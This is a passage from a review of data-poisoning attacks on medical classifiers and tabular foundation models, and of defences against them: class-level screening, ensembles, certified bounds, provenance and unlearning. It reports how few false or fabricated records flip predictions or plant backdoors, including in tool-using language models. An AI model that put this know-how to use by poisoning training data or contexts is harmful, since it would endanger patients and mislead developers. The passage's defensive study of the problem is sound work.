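A tabular foundation model first learns how labels tend to depend on the other columns, mostly from many synthetic tables. A user then gives it a table of labelled records, called the context, and a new, unlabelled record, and it predicts the label in a single pass. False records in the context can mislead it much as false training records mislead an ordinary classifier, but they take effect immediately.

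Alparslan tested contexts of at most 2,400 rows that contained an exact copy of the new record with the wrong label. One such copy flipped an average of 53% of the predictions that TabICL had got right, and 65% of those that TabPFN had. Three copies flipped 94% and 97%. A copy with the correct label flipped almost none, so the wrong label caused the flips, not the duplication.

TabPFN classifies a record by a weighted vote of the rows in its context, so Alparslan could see how one false row changed a prediction. In the predictions that flipped, the false row received 31% of the vote on average, usually more than any other single row but not a majority. The other votes for the wrong class came from genuine rows of that class. Their share rose from about 11% without the false row to 45% with it, because the model treated the false label as evidence that the new record belonged with those rows.

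The averages are weak evidence about medicine because only two of the 30 datasets are plainly about diagnosis. The others include wine, spam, electricity and credit. In the breast tumour dataset, a single row flipped 43% of TabICL's correct predictions and 90% of TabPFN's. In the mammography dataset, a single row flipped 20% of TabICL's and 29% of TabPFN's. Alparslan chose only numerical, two-class datasets on which both models did well, and warns that the results are not a rate for tabular data in general.

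He also trained three ordinary models on the same poisoned tables. One well-placed false row flipped 98.7% of the random forest's correct predictions, even though the forest had held up well against scattered errors. The figure was 52% for CatBoost (another method that combines many trees) and 1.8% for logistic regression. The forest was probably so vulnerable because each of its trees trains on a random sample that includes any given row about 63% of the time. A fully grown tree trained on the false row will usually put the matching patient in the same final group and predict the false label, so a clear majority of the trees vote for the wrong answer. Logistic regression fits one set of weights to all 2,400 rows, so a single row barely changes them.

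A single false row did not change the prediction in any case where the data also contained a genuine, correctly labeled record identical to the patient's. But clinical records with many precise measurements will seldom have an exact match.

The attack needs very few false records, but it targets only one patient's prediction. The attacker must be able to write to the table and must know all of that patient's values before the prediction is made. Other patients are hardly affected. Across the 30 datasets, a standard measure of how well the two foundation models ranked the remaining cases changed by no more than 0.001 on average.

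The timing may matter more for hospitals. Locking a model's parameters protects an ordinary classifier from new false records, but it would not protect a tabular foundation model that read its context from a table staff were still adding to. Alparslan points out that somebody could also delete the false row after the prediction. A fixed context would restore the protection, provided its records were sound when the developer chose them.

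### Errors across a whole class

An attack on a whole class has to change the predictions for many different patients, despite genuine records of similar patients that support the correct predictions. The random flips in the MIMIC-III experiment are a poor guide to such an attack because they changed labels in both directions. If 60% of the patients with some pattern of results have a disease and a random 20% of all labels are reversed, 56% will still be labelled sick. If 20% of the sick patients' labels are reversed and the rest are left alone, the figure drops to 48%, and a model that predicts the majority label will switch from sick to healthy.

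In 2020, Zhao and Lao measured the damage from poisoning class by class. They took a neural network that already recognised ten kinds of photograph and trained it further on 1,000 more, half of them poisoned. Its accuracy on trucks fell by 51 percentage points. No other class lost more than about 5 points, and a few improved slightly. When they only relabelled the truck pictures in the poisoned half, accuracy on trucks fell by just 8 points, so most of the damage depended on specially altered images.

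Another experiment used ImageNet, a much larger collection with about a thousand classes. Adding 100 poisoned images to 1,000 genuine ones lowered accuracy on the target class by 62 points. The poisoned images made up 9% of the last batch of training data, but a tiny share of all the images the network had learned from. For a hospital that adapts a vendor's model to its own patients, the share of false records in the data used for that adaptation may matter more than their share of all the training data.

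These figures may not hold for patient records, for two reasons. Zhao and Lao mainly assumed an attacker who knew the training data and the learning algorithm, though they say the method also works with less knowledge. Also, an image has thousands of pixels that can change slightly without anyone noticing, while a thyroid record has 29 values, many of them yes or no.

The ECG study by Zahir-Ismail and Shukla is one of the few tests of this aim on clinical data. The researchers kept half of their 26,490 heartbeats for testing and divided the rest among five participants. The malicious participants relabelled one of the five types of heartbeat as another. With one malicious participant, overall accuracy fell by 0.6 or 1.5 points, depending on how the researchers divided the model between the participants and the server. With two, it fell by 5.7 or 6.3 points. When two participants instead gave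 all their heartbeats the same label, accuracy fell by 55 or 62 points.

Zahir-Ismail and Shukla conclude that the system is more vulnerable to the untargeted attack than to the targeted one. But the targeted attack involved far fewer wrong labels, and overall accuracy is bound to understate its effect. If the five heartbeat types were equally common and the other four were unaffected, a 6.3-point fall in overall accuracy would mean that the model missed an extra 31% of the targeted heartbeats. The researchers note that an attacker could spoil the results for one class while overall accuracy stayed fairly high. The federation was also small, with five participants, so each had ten times the weight of a hospital among fifty.

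In a rare comparison of two attacks on the same data, Nassiri and colleagues found that a backdoor needed only a small fraction of the false rows that it took to visibly damage classification of a whole class. The data were network traffic, and two tabular foundation models, TabPFN and TabICL, were given 2,000 labelled rows to distinguish malicious traffic from harmless. Ten poisoned rows were enough for a backdoor that worked at least 96% of the time. Relabelling malicious rows as harmless, which is closer to hiding a disease, had very little effect at 10%, and both models remained more than 99% accurate. At 20%, TabPFN still scored 99%, but TabICL fell to 88%, with large differences between runs.

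The 2022 backdoor study by Joe and colleagues contains a similar hint from real patients. When they poisoned 5% of the training data to make models miss deaths, the models also became worse at predicting deaths in records without the trigger. They explain that only 13.5% of the training patients had died, so the poisoning had used up more than a third of those examples. At 2%, there was little sign of this decline. The result gives only a rough idea of when accuracy on a whole class begins to fall, because the decline came partly from removing genuine deaths, which adding invented patients would not do.

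Very little other work of this kind uses clinical records. Chang and colleagues surveyed security research on health care AI and found that 41% of it concerned diagnosis from images and about 2% concerned predicting disease risk. The 2014 study added artificial records to health data, but its free abstract gives no poisoning rates. None of the experiments in the table added invented patients to a diagnostic dataset to make a model miss one disease, so they don't show how many false records it would take to poison the thyroid classifier.

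### Does a fixed number work at any size?

Abtahi and colleagues claim that 100 to 500 poisoned samples are enough regardless of dataset size. They base this partly on experiments by Souly and colleagues, which tested backdoors in language models.

Souly and colleagues looked at two stages of training. In pretraining, when a model first learns from a huge body of text, the success of the backdoor depended on the number of poisoned samples and not at all on the amount of ordinary text. In fine-tuning, when developers adapt the model with a smaller set of examples, the number needed for a given success rate grew roughly in line with

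$$\log \log n$$

where $n$ is the size of the dataset. This function is almost flat. With natural logarithms, it rises from 1.93 for a thousand examples to 2.63 for a million, so a dataset a thousand times as large would need only about 36% more poisoned samples.

*SilentCall* (September 2026), a study of backdoors in language models that operate software tools, supports the principle but not the range. The researchers trained a model 161 times with different mixtures of poisoned and ordinary examples. Whether the backdoor took hold depended on the number of poisoned examples, and their share of the data had no consistent effect. But no backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, which in some runs made up 49% of the data, and success became common only at about 1,000. The number needed may therefore be nearly constant within one experiment but differ several-fold between experiments.

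Extra clean data fail to dilute a backdoor because the trigger hardly ever occurs in them. Suppose that a training set contains $g$ genuine records that look like the false ones, that a share $q$ of those patients are sick, and that someone adds $m$ false records labelled healthy. The share labelled sick is then

$$\frac{q\,g}{g+m}$$

For a backdoor, $g$ is close to zero. Nothing in the genuine data contradicts the false records, and adding a million more patients without the trigger would not change that. The attacker needs only enough false records for the model to learn the association.

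For a class-wide error, the false records have to resemble real patients, and $g$ grows with the dataset. The earlier example had 100 real patients with the same results, 80 of them sick. Adding 100 false records lowered the share labelled sick to 40% and reversed the prediction. With 1,000 such patients, the same 100 false records would leave 73% labelled sick, and the model would still predict the disease. The number needed would rise in proportion to the number of similar real patients. This is only a rough model, because a real classifier generalises from one group to another, and the altered truck pictures did far more damage than relabelled ones. It is still a good reason not to assume, without testing, that the fixed number for backdoors also applies to whole classes.

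The clinical experiments don't show whether an attack's success depends on the number of false records or on their share of the dataset, because the dataset stayed the same size and both rose together. The ECG backdoor failed at 1% and worked at 5%, so it might have needed a few hundred false recordings or a few per cent of the dataset. To find out which, researchers would have to keep the number of false records fixed while adding increasing numbers of genuine ones, as researchers did with text in the language-model studies, and then measure sensitivity for the target class.

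The poisoning rate can also mislead by understating the threat when a disease is rare. A dataset of 100,000 patients might contain only 100 with a condition that affects one person in a thousand. A hundred false records would be only about 0.1% of the data but would equal the number of genuine cases. Chang and colleagues similarly warn that in unbalanced population health data, a few altered records can disproportionately affect a small group.

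Pooling records in a large consortium would give a hospital little protection against a backdoor if the language-model results hold for clinical data. It should give more protection against a class-wide error, but only as far as the other hospitals contribute correctly labelled patients with the disease. A partner that contributed records from a million healthy people and no cases would greatly lower the poisoning rate but leave that disease almost as exposed as before.

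## Would a class-wide error be noticed?

Suppose a developer tests a classifier on 10,000 patients, 200 of whom have a certain disease. The model finds 180 of the 200, a sensitivity of 90%, and wrongly diagnoses 180 healthy people. That makes 200 mistakes, so its accuracy is 98%. The developer then retrains it on data that include fabricated records, and its sensitivity falls to 45%, so it misses 110 patients instead of 20. If it still wrongly diagnoses 180 healthy people, its accuracy falls by only 0.9 percentage points, to 97.1%.

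When the damage is confined to one class, and $\pi$ is the share of test patients who belong to it,

$$\Delta_{\text{accuracy}} = \pi \times \Delta_{\text{sensitivity}}$$

The disease here affects 2% of patients, so a 45-point loss of sensitivity lowers accuracy by only 0.9 points. For a disease that affects one patient in a thousand, the same loss would lower accuracy by less than 0.05 points.

Chance alone would not explain a 0.9-point drop in accuracy in a test this large, because the standard error is about 0.14 points. But an accuracy of 97.1% still looks good, so a developer could easily attribute the drop to a new mix of patients. A developer would not explain a sensitivity of 45% that way.

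Experiments also show accuracy falling less than sensitivity. In *Protecting machine learning from poisoning attacks*, Bena, Anisetti and colleagues (2025) flipped between 2% and 11% of the labels in two datasets, one of molecules and one of emails, always in the same class. On average, accuracy fell from about 92% to 86%, and sensitivity for the target class fell from about 93% to 78.5%. Accuracy fell nearly half as much as sensitivity because half of the records belonged to that class. If only 2% of a hospital's patients had the disease, the same loss of sensitivity would lower accuracy by only a fiftieth as much.

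Developers therefore need to check results class by class, though this can produce false alarms. Suppose a disease has only 10 patients in the test set, and the developer investigates if the model finds six or fewer. A model whose true sensitivity is 45% would trigger an investigation about 90% of the time, and a sound model only 1.3% of the time. But with 50 such diseases to check, the chance of at least one false alarm is 47%. Developers also can't test every subgroup an attacker might choose.

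The test patients need to come from somewhere other than the training pool. Suppose the developer splits a contaminated pool at random, and the test set includes the 10,000 genuine patients and 200 fabricated records that resemble the disease but are labeled healthy. A sound model classifies 180 of the fabricated records as sick, and these count as errors because the labels are false. The poisoned model classifies only 90 of them as sick, but makes 90 more errors than the sound model on the genuine patients. Each model makes 380 errors in total, so their accuracy is the same. Sensitivity would still reveal the problem, as long as the genuine patients are labeled correctly.

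Clinicians should confirm the test diagnoses themselves, and people who can add training records should not be able to change the test records. The developer should test each version of the model on the same patients, so that a change in the score reflects a change in the model.

### Screening for unusual records

Testing can reveal damage, but a developer would rather find the false records before training. A simple screen looks for records that are far from others with the same label. The developer averages the records in each class to find its centre $\mu_y$, and keeps a record with features $x$ and label $y$ only if

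$$\lVert x - \mu_y \rVert \le r_y$$

where $r_y$ is the greatest distance allowed for that class.

In *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) calculated how much damage an attacker could do despite a screen of this kind, combined with a similar check along the line between the two centres. They began with an ideal case in which the developer knows the true centres. On two sets of images, the error rate stayed at or below 4% under every attack they tried, even when the added records amounted to 30% of the genuine ones. On film reviews, adding 3% raised the error rate from 12% to 23%. They attribute the difference to the large number of irrelevant features in the reviews, which gave an attacker more room. A thyroid record has only 29 values, so it presumably gives an attacker much less room.

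In practice, developers have to calculate the centres from data that may already contain false records. When the centres were calculated this way, adding 30% false data raised the error rate on one of the image sets to 40%. With 5% or less, the researchers could still guarantee that the damage would be small. A hospital with even a modest collection of verified records should therefore use those records to calculate the centres.

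The guarantees assume that the dataset is large enough for training and test errors to be similar, and that unusual genuine records have little influence on the model. The second assumption is doubtful in medicine, because patients with rare diseases often have unusual records. Steinhardt and colleagues also measured only overall error, so their results give little evidence of how well a screen can protect a single class.

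Fabricated records that resemble real patients are harder to find. Their values are plausible, both individually and in combination, because they match people who really have the disease. Only the label is wrong, so a screen has to check whether each label fits the other values. Genuine records can fail that check too. A record with high TSH and a healthy label might be fabricated, but it might also contain a clerical mistake or belong to a patient recovering from another illness, which can temporarily raise TSH.

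These false alarms do more harm when the disease is rare. Suppose a training set contains records from 10,000 genuine patients, 200 of whom have the disease, and 50 fabricated records. A screen that flags 40 of the fabricated records and 2% of the genuine ones will produce 240 alarms, five out of six of them false. If 60 of the genuine patients it flags have the disease, a developer who deletes every flagged record loses 30% of the real cases. That loss alone could lower the model's sensitivity. Having someone review the flagged records is safer, but at 15 minutes each, 240 records would take 60 hours.

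Bena and colleagues avoided filtering partly because of false positives, but they did test what would happen if a developer could remove exactly the poisoned records. Sensitivity still averaged only 84% on the molecules and 87% on the emails, compared with 94% and 91% before the attack. The poisoned records in that experiment were genuine members of the target class with flipped labels, so removing them left the model with fewer training examples. Removing fabricated records perfectly would work better, because it would leave the original dataset intact.

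Any screen can fail against an attacker who anticipates it. For this reason, Berghoff and colleagues recommend combining several kinds of protection, and *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) focuses on defences with provable guarantees.

### Testing a batch before accepting it

A developer can also apply the accuracy tracking that the 2014 study proposed to each new batch of records. Before accepting a month of data from a clinic, the developer trains one copy of the model with the new data and one without it, then compares their accuracy for each class on the guarded test patients. This can expose harmful records that look entirely normal, because it measures their effect on the predictions.

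Because both copies classify the same patients, the developer can count how many classifications change. In the opening example, 90 of the 180 sick patients whom the old model detected would be reclassified as healthy. A few classifications may change even when a batch is harmless, because training usually involves some randomness. Training each copy several times shows how many changes to expect from randomness alone.

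The method works only if the existing model is sound and a single batch contains enough false records to change the model visibly. Small losses can add up, so the developer should compare each new version with the oldest trusted one as well as with last month's. Genuine data can also fail the test, for instance if a clinic sees much milder cases than the others.

In *Abstract Gradient Training*, Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025) calculated the worst effect a training batch could have, rather than measuring its actual effect. They first trained a network to tell normal retinal scans from abnormal ones, leaving out scans that showed drusen (small deposits under the retina), the rarest condition in the dataset. They then retrained the network's final layer on batches of 6,000 scans, half of them showing drusen, assuming that someone might have tampered with some of the drusen scans.

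If the attacker could falsify only the labels, accuracy was guaranteed to be no worse than the original network's as long as fewer than about 600 labels per batch, or 20% of the drusen scans, were false. The guarantee weakened faster when the attacker could also alter the scans. This is one of the few results of its kind on medical data, and the scenario is close to a hospital adding a new condition to an existing model. But few hospitals have 3,000 examples of a rare disease for every batch, and the guarantee doesn't cover sensitivity to drusen.

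### Comparing data by source

If several hospitals contribute data, the developer can train a model on all but one of them, predict the labels at the one left out, and look for a class where the predictions and labels disagree far more than they do elsewhere. Suppose the other hospitals label 80% of patients with a certain pattern of results as sick, but one hospital labels only 60 of its 100 such patients that way. The standard error is 4 percentage points, so chance would very rarely produce a 20-point gap.

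This comparison assumes that most contributors are honest, that each record correctly states where it came from, and that the same results mean roughly the same thing at every hospital. Hospitals often differ for innocent reasons, such as using a different laboratory or a stricter definition of the disease. If the disease is rare, each hospital may also have too few patients to compare, such as four each when 200 cases are spread evenly over 50 hospitals.

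*Unleashing the potential of prompt engineering for large language models*, a review of work on language models, lists cross-source verification as one way to keep malicious samples out of training data. There seems to be little published evidence on how well this works with clinical records. According to *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, US privacy rules allow hospitals to analyse patient data for operations or research under certain conditions, but most hospitals avoid large-scale searches for anomalies in identifiable records because they worry about compliance.

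### Splitting the data among many models

Another defence leaves the false records in the dataset and limits how many models they can influence. In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) divide the training set into separate parts and train one model on each. A fixed formula assigns each record to a part based only on its contents, so adding a record cannot change where the others go. The models then vote on how to classify each new patient.

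One added record can change only one part, and therefore only one vote. If $a$ models vote for the winning class and $b$ for the runner-up, the prediction is certain to survive

$$\left\lfloor \frac{a-b-t}{2} \right\rfloor$$

added records, where $t$ is 1 if a tie would go to the runner-up and 0 otherwise. If 40 of 50 models vote "sick" and a tie would count as "healthy", the diagnosis is safe against any 14 added records. A fifteenth could make the vote 25 to 25.

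A developer can turn these guarantees for individual patients into one for a whole class, without knowing which records are false or whether any are. If 150 of the 200 test patients with the disease have a correct diagnosis that no 14 added records can change, then 14 false records cannot push sensitivity on those 200 patients below 75%.

The size of the guarantee varies widely between datasets. For handwritten digits, Levine and Feizi could guarantee at least half of the test predictions against more than 500 added images. For traffic signs the figure was 20, and for a harder set of small photographs it was nine. They could protect against many more false labels if they assumed that the images were genuine, but that assumption doesn't hold for fabricated records.

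Splitting the data also leaves each model with less to learn from. If 10,000 patients are divided among 50 models, each model gets about 200, and only about four of those have a disease that affects 2% of patients. Most of the models might never learn to recognise the disease, in which case a vote among them would miss it too.

Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) conjecture in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* that if the most efficient learning method needs $n$ clean records to make an accurate prediction, no defence can tolerate more than $N/n$ poisoned records in a training set of size $N$, up to a constant factor. They prove this for several simplified problems, but not in general.

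Suppose a model needs to see about 40 cases of a disease to recognise it. If 20% of patients have the disease, that takes 200 records, and if 2% have it, 2,000. With 10,000 records in the training set, $N/n$ is 50 for the common disease and 5 for the rarer one. Because the constant is unknown, these are not real safety limits, but comparing them suggests that a model can tolerate only a tenth as many false records for a disease ten times as rare. The conjecture also implies that a larger dataset with the same mix of patients can tolerate proportionally more false records. This fits the earlier argument that similar genuine patients dilute a class-wide attack.

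Learning methods that need fewer examples should be harder to poison. Wang and colleagues doubled the guaranteed resistance to poisoning on one set of images and tripled it on another by training on varied copies of each image. It is less obvious how to vary a thyroid record without making its label wrong.

Bena and colleagues tested this approach on tabular data, using much smaller ensembles of 3 to 33 models. On the emails, splitting the data this way raised sensitivity by an average of 1.4 percentage points over a single undefended model. Their own method, which sends the most suspicious records to one model so that the others can outvote it, raised it by 2 points. It helped mainly when more than 5% of the labels were false.

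On the molecules, an ensemble did worse than a single model (72% sensitivity against 79%), even when the researchers used their knowledge of which labels were false to divide the data. They blame the small dataset and the concentration of false labels in a few clusters. Patients with a particular disease could easily form such a cluster, so a hospital should test an ensemble on its own data before assuming it will help.

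### Proving limits on the damage

A method that Sosnin and colleagues published in 2025 gives certified bounds without an ensemble. Training changes a model's parameters in many small steps. At each step, the method calculates the lowest and highest value each parameter could have reached if an attacker had tampered with up to a chosen number of records, and it carries these ranges into the next step. After training, the developer checks whether every model within the final ranges would give a patient the same prediction. If so, no attack within the chosen limit could have changed that prediction.

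The calculation takes a few seconds for handwritten digits, whereas an ensemble of 3,000 models takes about 20 hours. But the ensemble gave stronger guarantees in every comparison that Sosnin and colleagues made. The calculated ranges tend to be too wide because the method allows every parameter to take its worst possible value at once, which a single set of false records usually couldn't cause. The researchers often needed large batches or short training to get a useful guarantee. The result also applies only to training that starts from the same parameter values and uses the records in the same order.

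Exact answers are possible for very small problems. Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, combined the attack, training and test into one optimisation problem and searched for the worst case. They used simple linear models and at most 320 training records. With 100 records, they could prove the worst case within an hour only for up to five flipped labels. On the same small datasets, earlier methods could not guarantee a single correct prediction. This is discouraging for rare diseases, where a hospital may have little data and most needs the guarantee.

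Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, studied how many labels an attacker would have to change to alter the prediction for one chosen case. They proved that finding the exact number is NP-complete even for linear classifiers. No known method for such problems stays fast as the dataset grows, so faster computers may not help enough. The researchers calculate upper and lower limits instead.

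All of these guarantees hold only up to a maximum number of false records, which the developer has to choose. A proof that 14 false records can't change a diagnosis doesn't apply if there are 100, and a hospital usually has no good way to estimate how many there are.

### MEDLEY and disagreement between models

Voting hides disagreement between models, and that disagreement may itself be a warning. In *Leveraging Imperfection with MEDLEY A Multi-Model Approach Harnessing Bias in Medical AI*, Abtahi, Astaraki and Seoane (2025) propose MEDLEY (Medical Ensemble Diagnostic system with Leveraged Diversity). To make bias and uncertainty visible, it runs several different models on the same patient and shows clinicians the minority opinions as well as the most common one. They tried it with more than 30 language models on invented cases. In 12 of these cases, agreement ranged from 48% for a form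 of dementia to 95% for sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease.

In *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, Abtahi and his co-authors propose using MEDLEY to look for poisoning. A hospital would first record how often its models normally disagree. It would then watch for a rise in disagreement that affects one group of patients, starts suddenly or is limited mostly to one kind of decision. For a model that detects pneumonia, they suggest comparing the current version with the previous two and with other companies' models. Radiologists would review the cases where the models disagree.

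The overall rate of disagreement between the old and new versions would be a poor warning sign. In the opening example, they differ on 90 of 10,000 patients, or 0.9%. Even expert radiologists disagree on about 3% to 5% of cases, according to the article, so a hospital could easily overlook such a small increase. But the new version clears 90 of the 360 people the old one had called sick, or 25%. A hospital could calculate that figure on the day it installs the update, before anyone knows the true diagnoses.

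The proposal works only if at least one of the models has not learned the error. Abtahi and his co-authors rely heavily on differences in design, and take it as a sign of legitimate change when differently built models agree with one another but not with older versions. That seems too trusting, because models of different designs can learn the same error from the same false records. Models trained on separate data would provide a better comparison.

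The authors call the use of MEDLEY against poisoning "unvalidated". They have not assessed its cost or clinical feasibility, and they leave open how many alerts it would produce and how many would be false.

### Checking a model in use

A clinic using a model can compare the model's predictions with the diagnoses that doctors later confirm. To do this, it needs to store each prediction with the model version that made it, link the prediction to the patient's confirmed diagnosis, and calculate sensitivity separately for each disease.

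Noticing a class-wide error need not take many patients if the disease is fairly common. A clinic that sees 500 people a month, 2% of whom have the disease, will see 20 cases in two months. If it investigates whenever the model misses six or more of those 20, a model with 90% sensitivity would set off a false alarm about 1% of the time, and a model with 45% sensitivity would trigger the alarm more than 99% of the time. If the disease affects one person in 10,000, the same clinic would need about 33 years to see 20 cases, so hospitals would have to combine their results.

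Confirming the diagnoses can take longer than collecting the patients. A blood test may confirm hypothyroidism within days, while a missed cancer may not become apparent for years. This delay is partly why Abtahi and his co-authors expect poisoning to go unnoticed for so long.

If doctors order a confirming test only for patients whom the model classifies as sick, the comparison will include its false alarms but not the sick patients it classifies as healthy, so measured sensitivity could look perfect. The clinic can avoid this by also testing a random sample of the patients classified as healthy. In the opening example, 1,000 of those patients would include about two with the disease before the poisoning and about 11 after it. Testing them costs money and may be hard to justify if the test is invasive.

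Missed cases can also affect the next version of the model. If doctors accept a wrong prediction of "healthy" and record it as the diagnosis, it becomes a false label in the next training set. Abtahi and colleagues list this kind of feedback among the biases in clinical AI, though their example is a model that diagnoses a condition too often.

When sensitivity falls, the guarded test set helps to tell poisoning from a change in the patients or the laboratory. A locked model should give the same predictions for the old test patients as before. If it still does well on them but badly in the clinic, the patients or the measurements have probably changed, although the model may also have an error that affects a kind of patient missing from the test set.

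If the problem began with a new version of the model, and that version also does worse on the old test patients, the developer should look at what changed in training. Retraining the model while leaving out one new batch or one hospital at a time can show which records are responsible, but finding out whether anyone falsified them requires tracing them to their source.

Changes in medical practice are the hardest to distinguish from poisoning. If doctors raise the TSH level at which they diagnose hypothyroidism, newer records will correctly label as healthy some patients who would once have been diagnosed. A model trained on those records will appear to miss cases in the old test set, just as a poisoned model would. Clinicians would have to relabel the test patients using the new threshold to tell whether the model was wrong.

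## What can provenance and audits establish?

To find out whether anyone invented the patients in a suspect batch, an investigator needs to know where each record came from, who entered it and what happened to it afterwards.

### The history of a single record

For the woman with the underactive thyroid, a provenance system would keep details like these (the values are invented):

| Detail | Example | What an investigator can do with it |
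|---|---|---|
| Source | Clinic 12, with a TSH result from the city laboratory, sample 4471 | Ask the laboratory for its own record of the sample |
| Author | The doctor's user account | Find everything else entered from that account |
| Time | 3 March, 10:42 | Compare it with the times of the appointment and the blood test |
| Later changes | Diagnosis changed on 9 March, with the old value kept | See who changed the label, and when |
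| Dataset version | Versions 6 and 7 of the training set | Find every model trained on the record |

These details are useful only if nobody can quietly rewrite them. A common protection is a hash, a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a piece of data. Changing one digit of a TSH result produces a completely different hash. To protect a whole history, the system can include each hash in the calculation of the next:

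$$h_t = H(h_{t-1},\, e_t)$$

Here $e_t$ is the latest entry, $h_{t-1}$ is the previous hash and $H$ is the hash function. If someone alters the March diagnosis in June, the hashes from March onwards no longer match. Someone who controls the entire log could recalculate those hashes, so somebody else should hold a copy of the latest hash.

A digital signature shows which clinic supplied the data. The clinic signs each batch with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. An access log shows which account opened or changed each record, and might reveal that an account was in use while its owner was on holiday. Signatures identify a key and logs identify an account, not the person using them, so shared passwords weaken both.

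*Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance* (Stokes, England and Kane, 2021) describes a Microsoft system that combines several of these protections, adapted from one that checks the origin of photographs, videos and audio. The creator of a dataset calculates hashes of the data and labels, puts them in a signed file called a manifest, and registers the manifest in a ledger that makes later tampering visible. Before training, the developer recalculates the hashes and checks them against the manifest. The training software and the model have manifests too, so a user can trace a prediction back through the model to its training datasets.

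Stokes and colleagues contrast hash checks with statistical searches for poisoned data, which produce both false alarms and misses. A hash that no longer matches is near-certain evidence that the data changed, but it doesn't show whether the change was an attack or a doctor's correction.

### From a wrong prediction to a batch of records

Suppose version 6 of a thyroid classifier finds 90% of the sick patients in a guarded test set, and version 7 finds only 70%. The dataset history shows that version 7 added one batch from each of 12 clinics. The developer retrains the model 12 times, leaving out a different batch each time, and sensitivity recovers only when the 400 records from clinic 12 are left out. According to the provenance system, 40 of those records came from one user account on two evenings.

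That is a good lead, but it isn't yet evidence of fraud. A clerk might have been catching up on paperwork, or an import program might have filled in "healthy" wherever the diagnosis was blank.

The developer may not be allowed to see the clinics' records at all. Rose, Lycklama and colleagues (2024), in *UTrace*, developed a way to find a likely culprit while the records stay encrypted. In training, each record pushes the model's parameters in a particular direction, which depends on its gradient. The method takes one misclassified case $\hat z$, paired with the wrong answer, and compares its gradient with that of each training record $z$:

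$$s(z,\hat z)=\frac{\nabla \ell(z)\cdot\nabla \ell(\hat z)}{\lVert\nabla \ell(z)\rVert\,\lVert\nabla \ell(\hat z)\rVert}$$

A score near 1 means that learning from the record also pushed the model towards the mistake. The method combines the scores of each contributor's most relevant records and ranks the contributors. It stores compressed gradients from training because a contributor may have left the project or had to delete its data by the time an error appears. Rose and colleagues report that the method worked against ten attacks on image, text and malware data, but they did not test it on patient records.

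They also warn that a false accusation could have legal consequences for an innocent contributor. Li, Li and colleagues found in *Using Influence Functions to Unlearn Poisons* that even the most advanced versions of a related technique could not reliably link a model's error to the poisoned part of its training data. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) reports that two earlier tracing methods performed worse on unbalanced data. Medical data are usually unbalanced because most diseases are uncommon. If the error affects a whole class, genuine records from healthy patients with borderline results might also score highly. Such scores are best used to decide whose records to examine first.

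Tabular foundation models need a more detailed log, because someone can delete a false row after it has changed a prediction. Alparslan recommends making every prediction traceable by recording the rows the model read at the time, and notes that this can also deter attackers.

### Removing the records

Once the investigator has identified the false records, the developer has to remove them from every dataset that contains them and retrain the affected models. The provenance system determines how much genuine data the developer has to remove as well. If it records only which clinic supplied a batch, the developer has to discard all 400 records from clinic 12, including 360 from real patients.

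*OriginBlame* (Xue, 2026) studied how to remove one author's work from training data, using 219,555 Wikipedia pages. Deleting whole datasets removed up to 101 times as much data as necessary, while tracking individual records cut that to 1.3 times. The tracking slowed data processing by 1.3% to 19%, depending on the software and settings.

Two features of Xue's system would suit a hospital. It marks records as withdrawn before allowing permanent deletion, so a withdrawal is easy to undo if a suspicion proves wrong. It also never infers a missing origin. But it links the final record only to the original source and does not record the steps in between. A hospital would want those steps recorded, because a program that converts units or derives labels from billing codes can introduce errors.

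How well retraining works depends on how complete the list of false records is. In experiments reported in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, 1% of the training data had been manipulated, and retraining without 80% of that manipulated data was not enough to remove the harm. For the same reason, *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) rejects the usual assumption that other repairs should be judged against a retrained model.

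A class-wide error may be easier to repair than a backdoor. In the earlier example, 100 false records outweighed those of 100 similar patients, 80 of whom were sick. If the developer removes 80 of the false records, 20 remain, and 80 of the 120 records, or 67%, are labelled sick. A model that follows the majority would predict the disease again. With a backdoor, hardly any genuine records contain the trigger, so the false ones that remain could still be the majority.

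Machine unlearning aims to reduce the influence of particular records by adjusting the finished model instead of retraining it. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* reports that one method removed a well-known type of backdoor when only 10% of the manipulated data had been identified. But *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (2024) concludes that current methods offer limited benefit over retraining.

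Retraining a thyroid classifier with 29 features doesn't take much compute, so there is little reason to use another method. But a hospital that bought a large model may not have the training data. For that situation, Mozafari, Wani and colleagues (2025), in *Subtract the Corruption*, used a small set of examples containing the suspected kind of error to recover much of the performance lost to wrong labels.

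If the clinic stored each prediction with the model version that made it, it can also list every patient version 7 classified as healthy and decide whom to call back.

### Using origin to find poison before training

Provenance can also help before a model goes into use. In *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models* (2017), Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues proposed what they believed was the first defence to filter training data by origin. They reasoned that an attacker usually controls only some of the sources, so false records will cluster in those sources. Their method groups records by a chosen detail, such as the device that produced them, and compares models trained with and without each group, much like the batch test described earlier. It discards any group that makes the model worse on trusted data.

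Checking records in groups makes the damage easier to see, because a hundred false records together change a model much more than one does. It also saves computing time. Checking the 9,172 Garvan records one at a time would take more than 9,000 rounds of retraining, but if they came from 50 clinics, checking them by clinic would take about 50.

The IBM researchers tested the method on an artificial dataset with two features and on handwritten fours and zeros, not on health data, and they simulated the devices. With ten devices sending genuine data and two sending false data, poisoning reduced accuracy on the artificial dataset by about 20%. The defence began to help with 120 trusted records, and with 280 it did almost as well as removing exactly the false data.

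The defence could also lower accuracy. When each device supplied 50 records and 10% of the devices were dishonest, accuracy was 85.8% without the defence and 83.4% with it, presumably because the method discarded honest devices. Removing all the false data and nothing else gave 93.1%.

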